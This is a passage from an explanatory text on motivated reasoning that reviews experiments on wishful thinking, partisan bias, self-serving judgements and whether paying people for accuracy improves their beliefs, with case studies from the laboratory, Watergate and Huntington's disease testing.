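Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is the chance that it follows a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person minds waiting for it. Together these correspond to a in the biopsy illustration. M is the prize for being right, and λ is the mental effort of believing something other than what one saw, which is larger when the pattern is clear. Together M and λ correspond to s. The numerator includes a 2 because wishful thinking raises accuracy on safe patterns as well as lowering it on dangerous ones. So wishful thinking should shrink when the pattern is clearer or the prize is bigger, and grow when the loss is bigger.

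The prediction about clarity held in all four experiments. In the first, wishful thinking was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and less than 3 for the others.

The prediction about prizes mostly failed. The larger bonus didn't significantly reduce wishful thinking in any of the three experiments, even though it was 20 times the smaller one in the first, 80 times in the second and 200 times in the third. The first experiment had only 60 people, so its results are compatible with almost any effect. The other two were larger, and their results make it very unlikely that the larger bonus cut wishful thinking in half.

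Participants took longer over their answers when the bonus was larger and said they had concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate. The striped patch had already vanished from the screen, so they couldn't look at it again, even with £8 at stake.

The dots in the fourth experiment stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Here the larger bonus did make people more accurate, by 1.6 percentage points, but it still didn't reduce wishful thinking overall. About half of the participants said they never counted, and the bonus made no difference to their wishful thinking. It did reduce wishful thinking among the 38% who sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking with either bonus.

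This evidence is weaker than the rest because people chose whether to count, and those who did may already have been more careful. But it makes sense that a bonus would work by getting people to count. It can't make someone see a vanished pattern more honestly, but a person who has counted 53 red dots will find it hard to believe that most of the dots are blue.

The model also fails, though less clearly, to predict the effect of the size of the loss. In the second experiment, people could lose either 10p or £5 at a time. The larger loss made them more anxious (4.15 on a five-point scale, against 3.39), but wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rise twice that size would also fit the data. Both amounts were a fifth of the participant's starting money, so the difference between them may have felt smaller than it was.

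Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a different model, in which people can fool themselves freely up to a certain point but no further. That point depends on how unclear the evidence is. Within that limit, people don't weigh the comfort of a belief against its drawbacks, which would explain why neither the prize nor the size of the loss mattered much. If this is right, the formula a/(2s) is wrong for these experiments, and the woman waiting for her biopsy result would believe 40% even if the stakes doubled. Only better evidence would make her more accurate. This is close to Kunda's view that people can reach the answer they want only if they can find a reasonable justification for it.

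### When people hope for a gain

According to the comfort and cost theory, looking forward to a prize should distort belief just as dreading a loss does. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, for example, investors overestimate what their investments will earn.

Engelmann and colleagues compared losses with gains in their fifth experiment, with 600 people. Half started with £16 and lost 50p each time one of the two patterns appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p each time one of the patterns appeared. Over 32 trials both groups could expect to finish with £8, so they differed only in how the experimenters described the money. The group that lost money showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The group that gained money was about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain, which is the opposite of wishful thinking.

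Some of the second group may have been hedging. Someone who isn't sure can say "no gain" so that, if the gain doesn't come, she at least has a chance of the accuracy bonus. This fits the finding that the effect was small, and no longer significant, among people who said they liked risk.

The result doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people believe whatever would pay them most, because the same amount of money depended on the patterns in both groups. The people facing losses reported more anxiety and less excitement, so fear seems to matter more here than money.

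It may also explain why earlier laboratory research was inconclusive, since most of it offered people prizes. One experiment found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another found no sign that people revised their beliefs more readily when the news about their winnings was good. An unpublished 2011 study did find this effect, but a later team that repeated it found pessimism instead.

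In 2007 the psychologists Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of many earlier experiments. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the pair found that people tend to predict the outcome they want, but found no such tendency when people had to state a probability or say how confident they were. For example, a football fan may predict that her team will win on Saturday but, when asked for the odds, put its chances at 40%. She doesn't seem to have a false belief, and her prediction may be closer to cheering than to wishful thinking.

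Other experiments had a problem with the question they asked. In one, people looked at an ambiguous figure that could be a B or a 13, knowing that one reading would get them a nicer drink. They tended to see the one they wanted. But they may have thought their answer would decide which drink they got, and the experimenters couldn't reward accuracy because neither answer was correct. Engelmann and colleagues handled both problems better.

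### Political opinions and earlier beliefs

The participants in Amsterdam had no opinions about striped patches before they arrived. Much of the best-known work on motivated reasoning is about politics, where people do already have opinions.

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers to interpret. In one version, the table showed results for a skin cream for rashes. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with about 84% of those who didn't, so the cream appears to have done harm. Many people conclude instead that it works, because 223 is by far the largest number.

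Another version presented the same numbers as counts of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had gone up or down. The experimenters switched the labels for some participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban had worked and sometimes that it hadn't. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version than people who were bad with them. On the gun version, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and this gap was wider for them than for the other group. Kahan called this "motivated numeracy".

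The comfort and cost theory easily explains this. One voter's opinion has practically no effect on gun laws, so she loses almost nothing by being wrong about them, but she may lose a good deal by disagreeing with all her friends. So s is close to zero and a is not. If she is clever, she is also better at finding the answer that suits her.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. The finding that people read a table more accurately when it supports their side has held up better than the finding that this bias is stronger in people who are good with numbers.

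The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a more basic objection to experiments of this kind. People on opposite sides of politics want different things to be true, but they also already believe different things, and either difference could explain the results. Suppose a woman has read for years that gun bans reduce crime, and at first glance the table seems to show the opposite. She has good reason to think she has misread it, so she works out the percentages and gets the right answer. A man who has always thought that bans are useless sees what he expected, moves on and gets it wrong. Neither was swayed by what they wanted to be true. Most people would likewise check a calculator that gave a surprising total, whatever total they hoped for.

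This could even explain the part about numeracy, since working out the percentages only helps people who know how to do it.

Participants in Kahan's experiment had to say what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, so their opinions about guns had no bearing on the arithmetic. But people may quite reasonably let such opinions affect how long they spend on the arithmetic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that political opinions affect how well people read numbers, but much weaker evidence that wanting a particular answer does.

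The same problem has come up in research on bad news about one's own future. Some psychologists reported that people take less notice of bad news than of good news about events such as illness. Engelmann and colleagues mention that critics have argued the same results could appear if people were revising their beliefs in the ordinary way, in light of evidence.

### Choosing a side by lot

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by randomly assigning which answer each person will want. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, did this with 98 business students, paired as the two sides in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony and had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the driver had to pay whatever a real judge had decided after reading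 the same material.

Before negotiating, the students guessed what the judge had awarded, and a close guess earned them money or marks. Their guesses couldn't change the award. Even so, the plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than the defendants on average. In earlier experiments with the same case, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

The students also had a practical reason to judge the case correctly. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and the results counted towards their grades. The judge had awarded $30,560, so a plaintiff who held out for the full half hour, expecting much more, was left with $560 after $30,000 in fees. Yet 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Their guesses had differed by $41,800, compared with about $6,600 for pairs that settled, though these figures include some students who had extra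 instructions.

These students had to argue a case, and it is easier to argue for $60,000 if one thinks $60,000 is fair. Their bias may have come from this, the second of Bénabou and Tirole's reasons for overconfidence, rather than from a wish to comfort themselves. The effect on the defendant is much the same either way.

Earlier research by the same group suggests that the bias arises while people read. Students who learned their side before reading the testimony failed to reach a settlement more often than those who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment and found a substantially smaller difference in the same direction. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that people evaluate the information selectively. For example, a plaintiff might reread a witness's remark about the driver's speed and skim one about the motorcyclist's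 speed.

If so, giving people more to read may not help. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Background information about the dispute made the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement more self-serving, and the more self-serving they were, the longer the strikes lasted. This looks like the opposite of what happened with the dots, where people who gathered more information showed less wishful thinking. But counting dots gives one number, which is either above 50 or not, while a lot of background information about a dispute will include something to support each side.

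Students bargaining for marks differ from lawyers with clients. However, Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students assigned to one side or the other of a personal injury case, say that previous research has found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among practising lawyers too. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study that found a similar bias about fairness in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience removes the bias, because a lawyer who keeps getting less than she expected can always blame the judges.

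One intervention did work. Before half of the pairs negotiated, the experimenters told them that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to write down the weaknesses in theirs. Among these pairs, the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell to about $4,700, average legal costs fell by half, and only one pair in 23 failed to settle.

Suggestion may explain part of this. The instructions mentioned that judges often award plaintiffs less, and make defendants pay more, than they expect, so a student could have moved her guess in the right direction without thinking about her case. But in earlier experiments, the same researchers had simply told people about the bias, and it had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased and thought they were immune themselves. Writing the list therefore probably accounts for most of the effect. The students who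 wrote one had no more to gain from an accurate guess than those who didn't, and they wanted to win just as much.

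## Experiments that pay people to be accurate

The business students who listed the weaknesses in their own case judged it more accurately, although nobody paid them any more for a good guess. Economists have more often let people think however they like and paid them more for being right. If having a stake in accuracy makes people more accurate, a large enough payment should improve their judgments.

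### A month's income for a correct answer

Economists have often dismissed psychologists' evidence of bad reasoning by saying that people would get the answers right if enough money depended on them. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford prizes worth more than a month's income. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two of another kind with a bonus for being right. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of $1.30 or $130. The median student's income was about $120 a month.

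One question was about a 40-year-old woman who had a positive mammogram at a routine screening. One percent of women screened at her age have breast cancer. The test comes back positive for 80% of women who have cancer and for 9.6% of women who don't. The students had to say how likely she was to have cancer.

The easiest way to work this out is to imagine 1,000 such women. Ten of them have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. The other 990 don't have cancer, but 9.6% of them, or about 95, test positive anyway. So about 103 women test positive, and only eight of them have cancer. In symbols,

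P(cancer, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or about 7.8%. People usually give a much higher figure. Someone who answers 80% has ignored how rare the disease is and repeated how often the test detects it.

Other students answered questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind almost at once. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 shillings, but then the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120. The correct answer is 5 shillings, because the bat then costs 105 and the two together cost 110.

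The students who could win $130 took about 40% longer to answer than those who could win $1.30, so they evidently believed they could win the money and tried harder. But they were hardly more accurate. Even with the large bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. The only significant improvement was on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

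Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25%. They correctly predicted that mistakes would not disappear, but on every task they overestimated how much the money would help.

Rewording a question helped much more than the money did. In one task, students saw four cards with a number on one side and a colour on the other, and had to choose which ones to turn over to check that every even number had green on the back. Only 14% of answers were right. In another version with the same logic, students had to choose which customers to check to enforce the drinking age in a bar. This time 57% of answers were right, since most people can see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the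 16-year-old's drink.

Enke and colleagues think that most of these mistakes come from looking at a problem in the wrong way, which trying harder doesn't fix. Among students with the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. A student who has never learned to combine the 1% with the 80% can spend another two minutes on the question and still not know how. The bat-and-ball problem is different, because anyone who adds up the prices can see that 10 is wrong.

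Overconfidence may also be part of the explanation. Students rated their confidence in the card problems at 6.2 out of 7, although they got most of the number and colour version wrong. Someone who is sure of her answer has little reason to keep checking it, however much money depends on it.

The students in Nairobi were paid to be accurate and had no reason to hope that the woman had cancer or that the ball cost 10 shillings, yet most of them still answered incorrectly. This is strong evidence against the idea that people reason badly in experiments only because nothing depends on their answers.

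The experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that stakes improve accuracy in the long run, because it tested whether a stake makes people use what they already know, not whether it would make them learn more. The students heard about the bonus a moment before they saw the questions, so they couldn't study or ask a friend who had taken statistics. A bookmaker who loses money on bad odds has years to learn to set better ones.

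### A dollar or two for political facts

Payment has made more difference to people's answers about politics. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, an American survey asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Many political scientists took results like this to mean that the two parties' supporters have different beliefs about plain facts.

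Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, suspected that some people used these questions to cheer for their side. They asked Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance, with a time limit to discourage them from looking up the answers. In 2004 they paid some of their 618 respondents $1 for each correct answer, and in 2008 some of their 1,511 respondents $2.

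George W. Bush, a Republican, was president in both years. Republicans who underestimated unemployment therefore made a mistake that flattered their party, as did Democrats who overestimated it. Prior and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the percentage of unflattering mistakes from the percentage of flattering ones. Across the two surveys, payment reduced the bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. The margin of error on this drop is about five points, so payment may have removed nearly all the bias or hardly any of it.

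In 2008 a third group got no money for correct answers. Instead, they read on the screen that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was very important to be accurate. The answers in that survey were as follows.

| Answers in 2008 | No incentive | Appeal | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that flattered the respondent's party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
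| Mistakes that made the party look worse | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias (percentage points) | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The free appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, which suggests that people needed a reminder that the question was about facts more than they needed payment.

But the appeal made almost no difference to how many answers were correct. It mainly replaced mistakes that flattered people's own party with mistakes that didn't. The $2 payment did a little better, though in this survey the improvement was small enough to be chance. Across both surveys, payment raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%, which is stronger evidence that it helped.

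The incentives also made no difference to people who knew little about politics in general. Prior and colleagues found that knowledgeable people were more biased than less knowledgeable people without incentives, but not with them. The most knowledgeable people seem to have had better answers available and needed a reason to give them.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect in two experiments, one in a large national survey in 2008 and one online in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, Bullock's team also paid some people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further.

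Paying people to admit ignorance works because anyone who guesses gives up that payment. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and "don't know" earns 3. A Democrat is inclined to say that unemployment rose under a Republican president, but she privately gives that answer only a 25% chance of being right. Guessing would earn her 2.5 cents on average, so she does better to say that she doesn't know. People who were certain of their party's version of the facts would answer anyway. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognize how little they know.

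### Whether payment changes beliefs

If a dollar can halve someone's bias, it seems unlikely that she firmly believed her original answer. She may have known the truth and said something else, in which case the money made her more honest. Or she may have had no idea and, because she disliked the president, guessed that things were going badly. The money would then have made her think harder, or at least guess differently.

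Prior and colleagues found that incentives worked only on people who knew a fair amount about politics, which fits the idea that people were hiding what they knew. But the effect of paying people to answer "don't know" fits the idea that many were guessing. Both probably happened, though a survey of this kind can't show how common each was.

Many people may not have had a belief to hide. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review article in the Annual Review of Political Science, notes that people often make up their answers on the spot. A man who has never thought about the size of the federal debt has to give a figure when an interviewer asks, and his opinion of the president may be the first thing that comes to mind. If he is offered $2 for a correct answer, he may go on to remember a news report. It would be odd to say that he believed the first figure and then changed his mind.

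How far partisan answers support the parity objection depends on why people give them. People who guess and mistake their guess for knowledge are sincerely wrong, which makes them close to confabulators. But people who know the figure and still give an answer that favors their party are not deceived. They are closer to Frankfurt's orator, who wants his audience to see what kind of person he is. Their answers show that people with strong feelings about politics can be careless about the truth, but not that those feelings have distorted what they believe.

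Payment could also make some answers less sincere. A voter who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures may still give the official one if it earns her $2. The researchers would conclude that she had become less biased, when she had only worked out which answer they wanted. This is a serious problem for questions on which people distrust the official answer, but presumably a smaller one for questions about the price of petrol.

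The economist Bryan Caplan welcomed the findings in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a blog post that shares its title with his book. He had long argued that people are irrational about politics largely because being wrong has so little effect on their own lives. Nobody pays voters to be right about the economy, so answers given without a bonus may be the better guide to how people think when they vote. Prior and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that someone who hides an unwelcome fact from an interviewer may still consider it when voting. Their surveys didn't test this, so it remains a guess.

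### Judging news and remembering bad news

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true or false. This task tested their judgment, whereas a question about the unemployment rate mostly tests what people remember. Some participants were paid for correct answers, which made them more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30%.

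Most of this came from people becoming more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. Their accuracy ratings for these headlines rose by about half a standard deviation. This makes sense if people had been rejecting reports they could see were plausible. But to reject a false headline that suits their own side, people need some reason to think it's false, and a bonus doesn't give them one.

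The researchers also paid people to pick out the headlines that their political allies would like, and this made them less accurate at judging the news. This is one of the clearest results in favour of separating the two kinds of stake, because people could earn money in both cases but became more accurate only when the money depended on the truth. Rathje and colleagues also found that encouraging people to be accurate without paying them had some effect, as in Prior's survey.

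Payment seems to have less effect when the claims are new to people. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024) describes an experiment in which 350 online workers read 20 short messages about little-known research findings. The researchers had altered half of the messages to contradict the real finding. Workers had to share the messages they believed and discard the rest, and half of the workers earned 10 cents for each message they judged correctly. Payment didn't rid them of their partisan beliefs. They had little to judge by except whether a finding fitted their political views, and the payment gave them no information about what the study had found. The payment was very small, so this experiment alone can't show whether a larger one would have worked.

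Beliefs about oneself raise a different problem, because people may learn the truth about themselves and later stop believing it. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people an intelligence test, told them how they compared with some of the other participants, and asked them either soon afterwards or a month later how well they thought they had done. Good feedback had a lasting effect on people's opinion of their performance, while bad feedback lowered it at first but the effect wore off. People also remembered bad feedback less well than good feedback, much as Bénabou and Tirole supposed and as Darwin had noticed in himself.

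Zimmermann found that this bias was weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate. If people learn about the money only when they are asked to remember, they must still have the bad news in memory, because money cannot restore a lost memory. If they know about the money in advance, they may take more care to remember. Either way, the finding goes further than the political surveys, because it suggests that a stake in accuracy can affect what people keep in mind about themselves as well as what they tell an interviewer.

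### Football fans with $50 at stake

Sports fans are a good test of whether payment can overcome wishful thinking, because they want a particular result and will soon find out whether they were right. In 2012 the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked fans of American professional football to predict the winner of a single game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest, who supported neither side, served as a comparison. Simmons and Massey promised each person either $5 or $50 for a correct prediction.

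Fans were much more likely than neutral people to predict that the fans' team would win, even with $50 at stake. If a team has a 40% chance of winning, a fan who picks it instead of its opponent gives up an average of 20% of the prize, or $1 of a $5 prize and $10 of a $50 prize.

Some fans may have known that their team would probably lose but picked it anyway, because they would feel disloyal earning money from its defeat. Simmons and Massey tried to rule this out by asking people afterward whether they believed their own predictions. The optimism remained strong among those whose answers suggested they did. Such answers are uncertain evidence of what people believe, but they make the fans seem more sincere than the voters who changed their answers for a dollar.

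The fans didn't seem to lack effort or information. Many presumably knew more about their team than the neutral people did, but some of that knowledge gave them reasons for hope. A fan can remember last month's surprise victory, or decide that the injured quarterback was overrated. Because the better team often loses, nobody could prove her wrong before the game.

The prizes in this experiment worked no better than Engelmann's bonuses for judging striped patches or Grassi's raffle for choosing photographs. But the fans' results are stronger evidence than the raffle results, because the fans' prize money depended on the same judgement that their wishes had affected.

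### Having to justify a judgement

Besides money, accountability, or expecting to have to justify oneself to others, can make people care about getting an answer right. Doctors, managers and civil servants, for example, often have to explain their decisions to someone who can criticize them. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and found that it can make people think more critically, but only under fairly specific conditions.

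The most important condition is when people find out that they will have to justify their judgment. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people read the evidence in a criminal case, and the evidence they read first had too much influence on their verdicts. This bias disappeared if Tetlock told them before they started reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if he told them only afterwards. By then they had an opinion, and having to defend it gave them little reason to look for what was wrong with it.

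The audience also matters. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most self-critical when they don't know what their audience thinks and expect it to be well informed and interested in accuracy. People who know their audience's view often move towards it. For example, a junior analyst may have a lot at stake in her work, but if most of it depends on pleasing a boss who she knows likes a merger, she may find it easier to recommend the merger than to examine it.

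It also helps if the audience asks how people reached a decision instead of judging them by the outcome. A doctor who expects questions about her reasoning can prepare by checking it, but if she expects blame only when a patient gets worse, she may prepare a defence instead.

Accountability can even make people less accurate. When people predict a student's grades from the hours he studies, they tend to give the hours less weight if they also read irrelevant facts about his life. Tetlock and a colleague found that this effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions. These people apparently tried to use everything they had read, perhaps because leaving something out seemed harder to defend.

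Lerner and Tetlock thought that accountability corrects mistakes caused by inattention but does little about mistakes that people could avoid only with special training. Two decades later, Enke and colleagues got results in Nairobi that fit this well, although they used money rather than accountability. A student who has to explain her answer to the mammogram question may go over it again, but unless she has learned how to use the 1%, she will probably explain the same wrong answer more fully.

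### When a stake helps

Most of these results fit the rule that a stake in accuracy helps people who could already give a better answer but weren't trying hard enough or being candid, and does little for people who lack the skill or evidence to do better. Payment helped with the bat and ball problem, which needed effort, and with many of the political questions, which needed candour. It did little for students given the mammogram problem, most of whom lacked the skill to solve it, or for the online workers, who had no evidence about the findings they were judging.

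A rule like this can explain any result, because we can say that people lacked effort if payment works and skill if it fails. To avoid this, we need evidence of what people lacked that doesn't depend on whether payment worked. In Nairobi, the response times provide it, because the large bonus made students spend longer on every task but significantly improved their performance on only one. In Prior's surveys, earlier questions about politics had identified the people who knew little, and the incentives didn't help them.

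The rule also predicts that money should help more when a problem is easier to understand. Enke and colleagues gave students the mammogram problem, and a similar one about car accidents, in both percentages and whole numbers. The large bonus raised correct answers by 7.5 percentage points for the whole-number versions and lowered them by 2.7 points for the percentage versions. For the cards, it raised correct answers by 2.8 points in the bar version and lowered them by 4.8 points in the number and colour version. None of these changes was statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence for the rule. A better test would be to teach some students how to solve the problem, leave others untaught, and offer half of each group $130. If the rule is right, the bonus should help the taught students more, because they know the method but might be careless with it.

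The football fans fit the rule less well. They lacked evidence in the sense that nobody could be sure who would win, but neutral people had no better evidence and were less likely to pick the fans' team. If the follow-up questions are a good guide, the fans were also candid, and more effort would probably only have helped them find more reasons to be hopeful. They needed to want the result less, or to use a method that their wishes couldn't influence, such as copying the bookmaker's odds. A $50 prize gave them a reason to use such a method, but most probably didn't think they needed one.

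## People with much to lose outside the laboratory

The football fans could win $50 at most and had nothing at stake after the game. Outside the laboratory, someone's liberty or health may depend on what they say or believe. Researchers can rarely control such situations, but they can sometimes compare what a person said with an independent record.

### A witness and the tapes

Burglars working for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in June 1972. John Dean, a White House lawyer, had the job of keeping investigators from connecting the burglars to the President's staff. A year later he told a Senate committee that Nixon had known about this cover-up. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings. He had no diary, so he prepared it by going through newspaper cuttings and trying to remember what he was doing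 when each story appeared. Some writers were so impressed that they called him "the human tape recorder".

Soon afterwards, the committee discovered that Nixon had secretly recorded the conversations in his office. Hinton's example of an honest man who confabulates comes from this episode. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's sworn testimony with the transcripts of two meetings, the only transcripts that appeared to be complete.

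The first meeting was on 15 September 1972, when a grand jury had just charged the burglars and two minor organizers, but nobody more senior. Dean swore that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the organizers. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things, and warned that the cover-up might unravel one day. In the transcript, neither man says any of this at the start of the meeting. Dean never gave the warning, and instead predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did compliment him later in the meeting for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean didn't mention this striking phrase in his testimony.

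Dean did better on the meeting of 21 March 1973, which he had requested so that he could tell Nixon in private how serious things had become. He gave the senators an accurate account of the first hour, but he had done most of the talking in that hour, from a report he had prepared. Nixon's chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, then joined them for another 45 minutes, which Dean almost completely forgot. Nixon said several times on 21 March that he could get a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered this vividly, down to the way Nixon rolled back his chair, but swore that it happened on 13 March. The transcript for 13 March contains no such remarks.

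Many of these mistakes flattered Dean. In his version of the September meeting, the President praises him straight away, and Dean is modest and far-sighted. In his version of the March meeting, nothing memorable happens after he finishes his report. Neisser thought Dean had remembered the September meeting as he felt it should have gone.

Yet Dean was right about what mattered most. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay for silence. Haldeman and other senior officials went to prison, and Nixon resigned. Neisser explains that Dean had heard the same people pursue the same aims at many meetings, so he remembered what they kept saying even when he attached it to the wrong day.

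Dean had a strong stake in accuracy. He was accusing a president who denied everything, and if he had been caught lying, he could have lost his credibility and been tried for perjury. But he had also helped run the cover-up, so he had a stake in any version of events that made him look wiser. This may be why he was right about the cover-up and wrong about his own part in it. But the repetition of Nixon's remarks could explain Dean's accuracy just as well. With only one witness, we can't tell how well he would have remembered the same meetings with less at stake.

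We also can't be sure that Dean was always sincere. Neisser thought that on the whole he was, because the real conversations incriminated Nixon as much as the ones Dean described, so Dean had no need to invent anything. This is a good argument about the words Dean attributed to Nixon, but a weaker one about the warning he attributed to himself, which made him look better. Neisser allows that Dean may have misrepresented that warning deliberately.

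Cross-examination seems to have made Dean more specific without making him more accurate. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first admitted that he couldn't recall whether Nixon had made a particular remark. Baker kept asking, and Dean eventually said that one of the compliments was close to the exact language. He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Baker had no record to check Dean's answers against.

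### A blood test that few people take

Unlike Dean, who couldn't replay his meetings, people at risk of Huntington's disease can take a blood test that shows for certain whether they will get it. The disease gradually damages movement and thinking. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited the faulty gene. There is no cure, but the test result could help them decide when to have children or stop working.

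Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and hadn't taken the test when they joined the study. Over the next ten years, about 7% took it. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, but only 20% of participants said cost was an important reason for not being tested. Sixty percent said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

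Doctors regularly examined the participants for early signs of the disease but didn't tell them the results. The participants also estimated their own chance of having the gene. Untested people with few signs put it at about 40% on average, when their actual chance was about 50%. Those in whom the doctors saw unmistakable signs put it at only 52%, and 11% of them said they had no chance of having the gene.

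Their plans were optimistic too. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they didn't. Oster and colleagues found that those who were unsure mostly behaved like people who were sure they didn't have it, both in retiring and in changing their finances and leisure activities. Only the group with the most signs showed some evidence of retiring earlier.

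The comfort and cost theory fits these results, since a person who avoids the test can go on hoping, but other explanations are possible. People who grew up knowing that their risk was 50% may have kept repeating that figure. This can't explain why some said zero, but it could explain much of the gap among people with clear signs. Some may not have noticed their own symptoms, although the researchers partly allowed for this when they calculated the risk. The disease can also cause confusion, but people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, hardly adjusted their estimates either.

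Engelmann and colleagues point out that nobody varied how much these people wanted to be healthy. The data therefore show that people with a lot at stake can be badly wrong, but not that fear caused the mistakes.

A man who says "I'd rather not know" and puts his chances at 50% has passed up an opportunity to learn the truth, but he hasn't deceived himself about what he knows. The people who had clear signs and put their chances at zero are much better examples for the parity objection.

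### Debaters who have to argue one side

Debating competitions allow a more direct study of cause, because the organizers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a proposal. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Most were students, but they were experienced and badly wanted to win.

The debaters learned the topic and their side 15 minutes before they had to speak. After preparing, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

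Before they knew their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters on each side put the probability of facts that suited them about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. After listening to the other side for an hour in the debate, they could name more arguments for it, but the gaps were still about 5 and 8 points.

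These gaps are modest and much smaller than those in most laboratory studies. But the debaters' political views made a difference of only about 4.6 points to their beliefs about the facts, so a side they had held for 15 minutes affected those beliefs at least as much as their politics did.

Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy in a way that made it best to state one's real belief. A debater who gave a statement a probability of r percent won a prize with probability

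1 − (R − r/100)²,

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who said 70% would have a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. To see why honesty pays, suppose her real belief is 70%. If she says 90% instead, her chance rises to 99% if the statement is true but falls to 19% if it is false. By her own estimate, that lowers her overall chance from 79% to 75%.

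In the two online competitions, the prize was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The gap between the two sides' beliefs about facts was 7.5 points with the small prize and about 8 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but the margins of error are wide enough that the larger prize may have removed most of this gap or none of it.

The larger prize was also a weaker incentive than it looks, and debaters had much more to gain from winning the debate. The competition judges, who had no side to defend, answered the same questions and had a 69.3% chance of winning the prize, compared with 65.3% for debaters on the €50 questions. Bias therefore cost a debater about €2 on each question the researchers selected for payment, and they selected very few.

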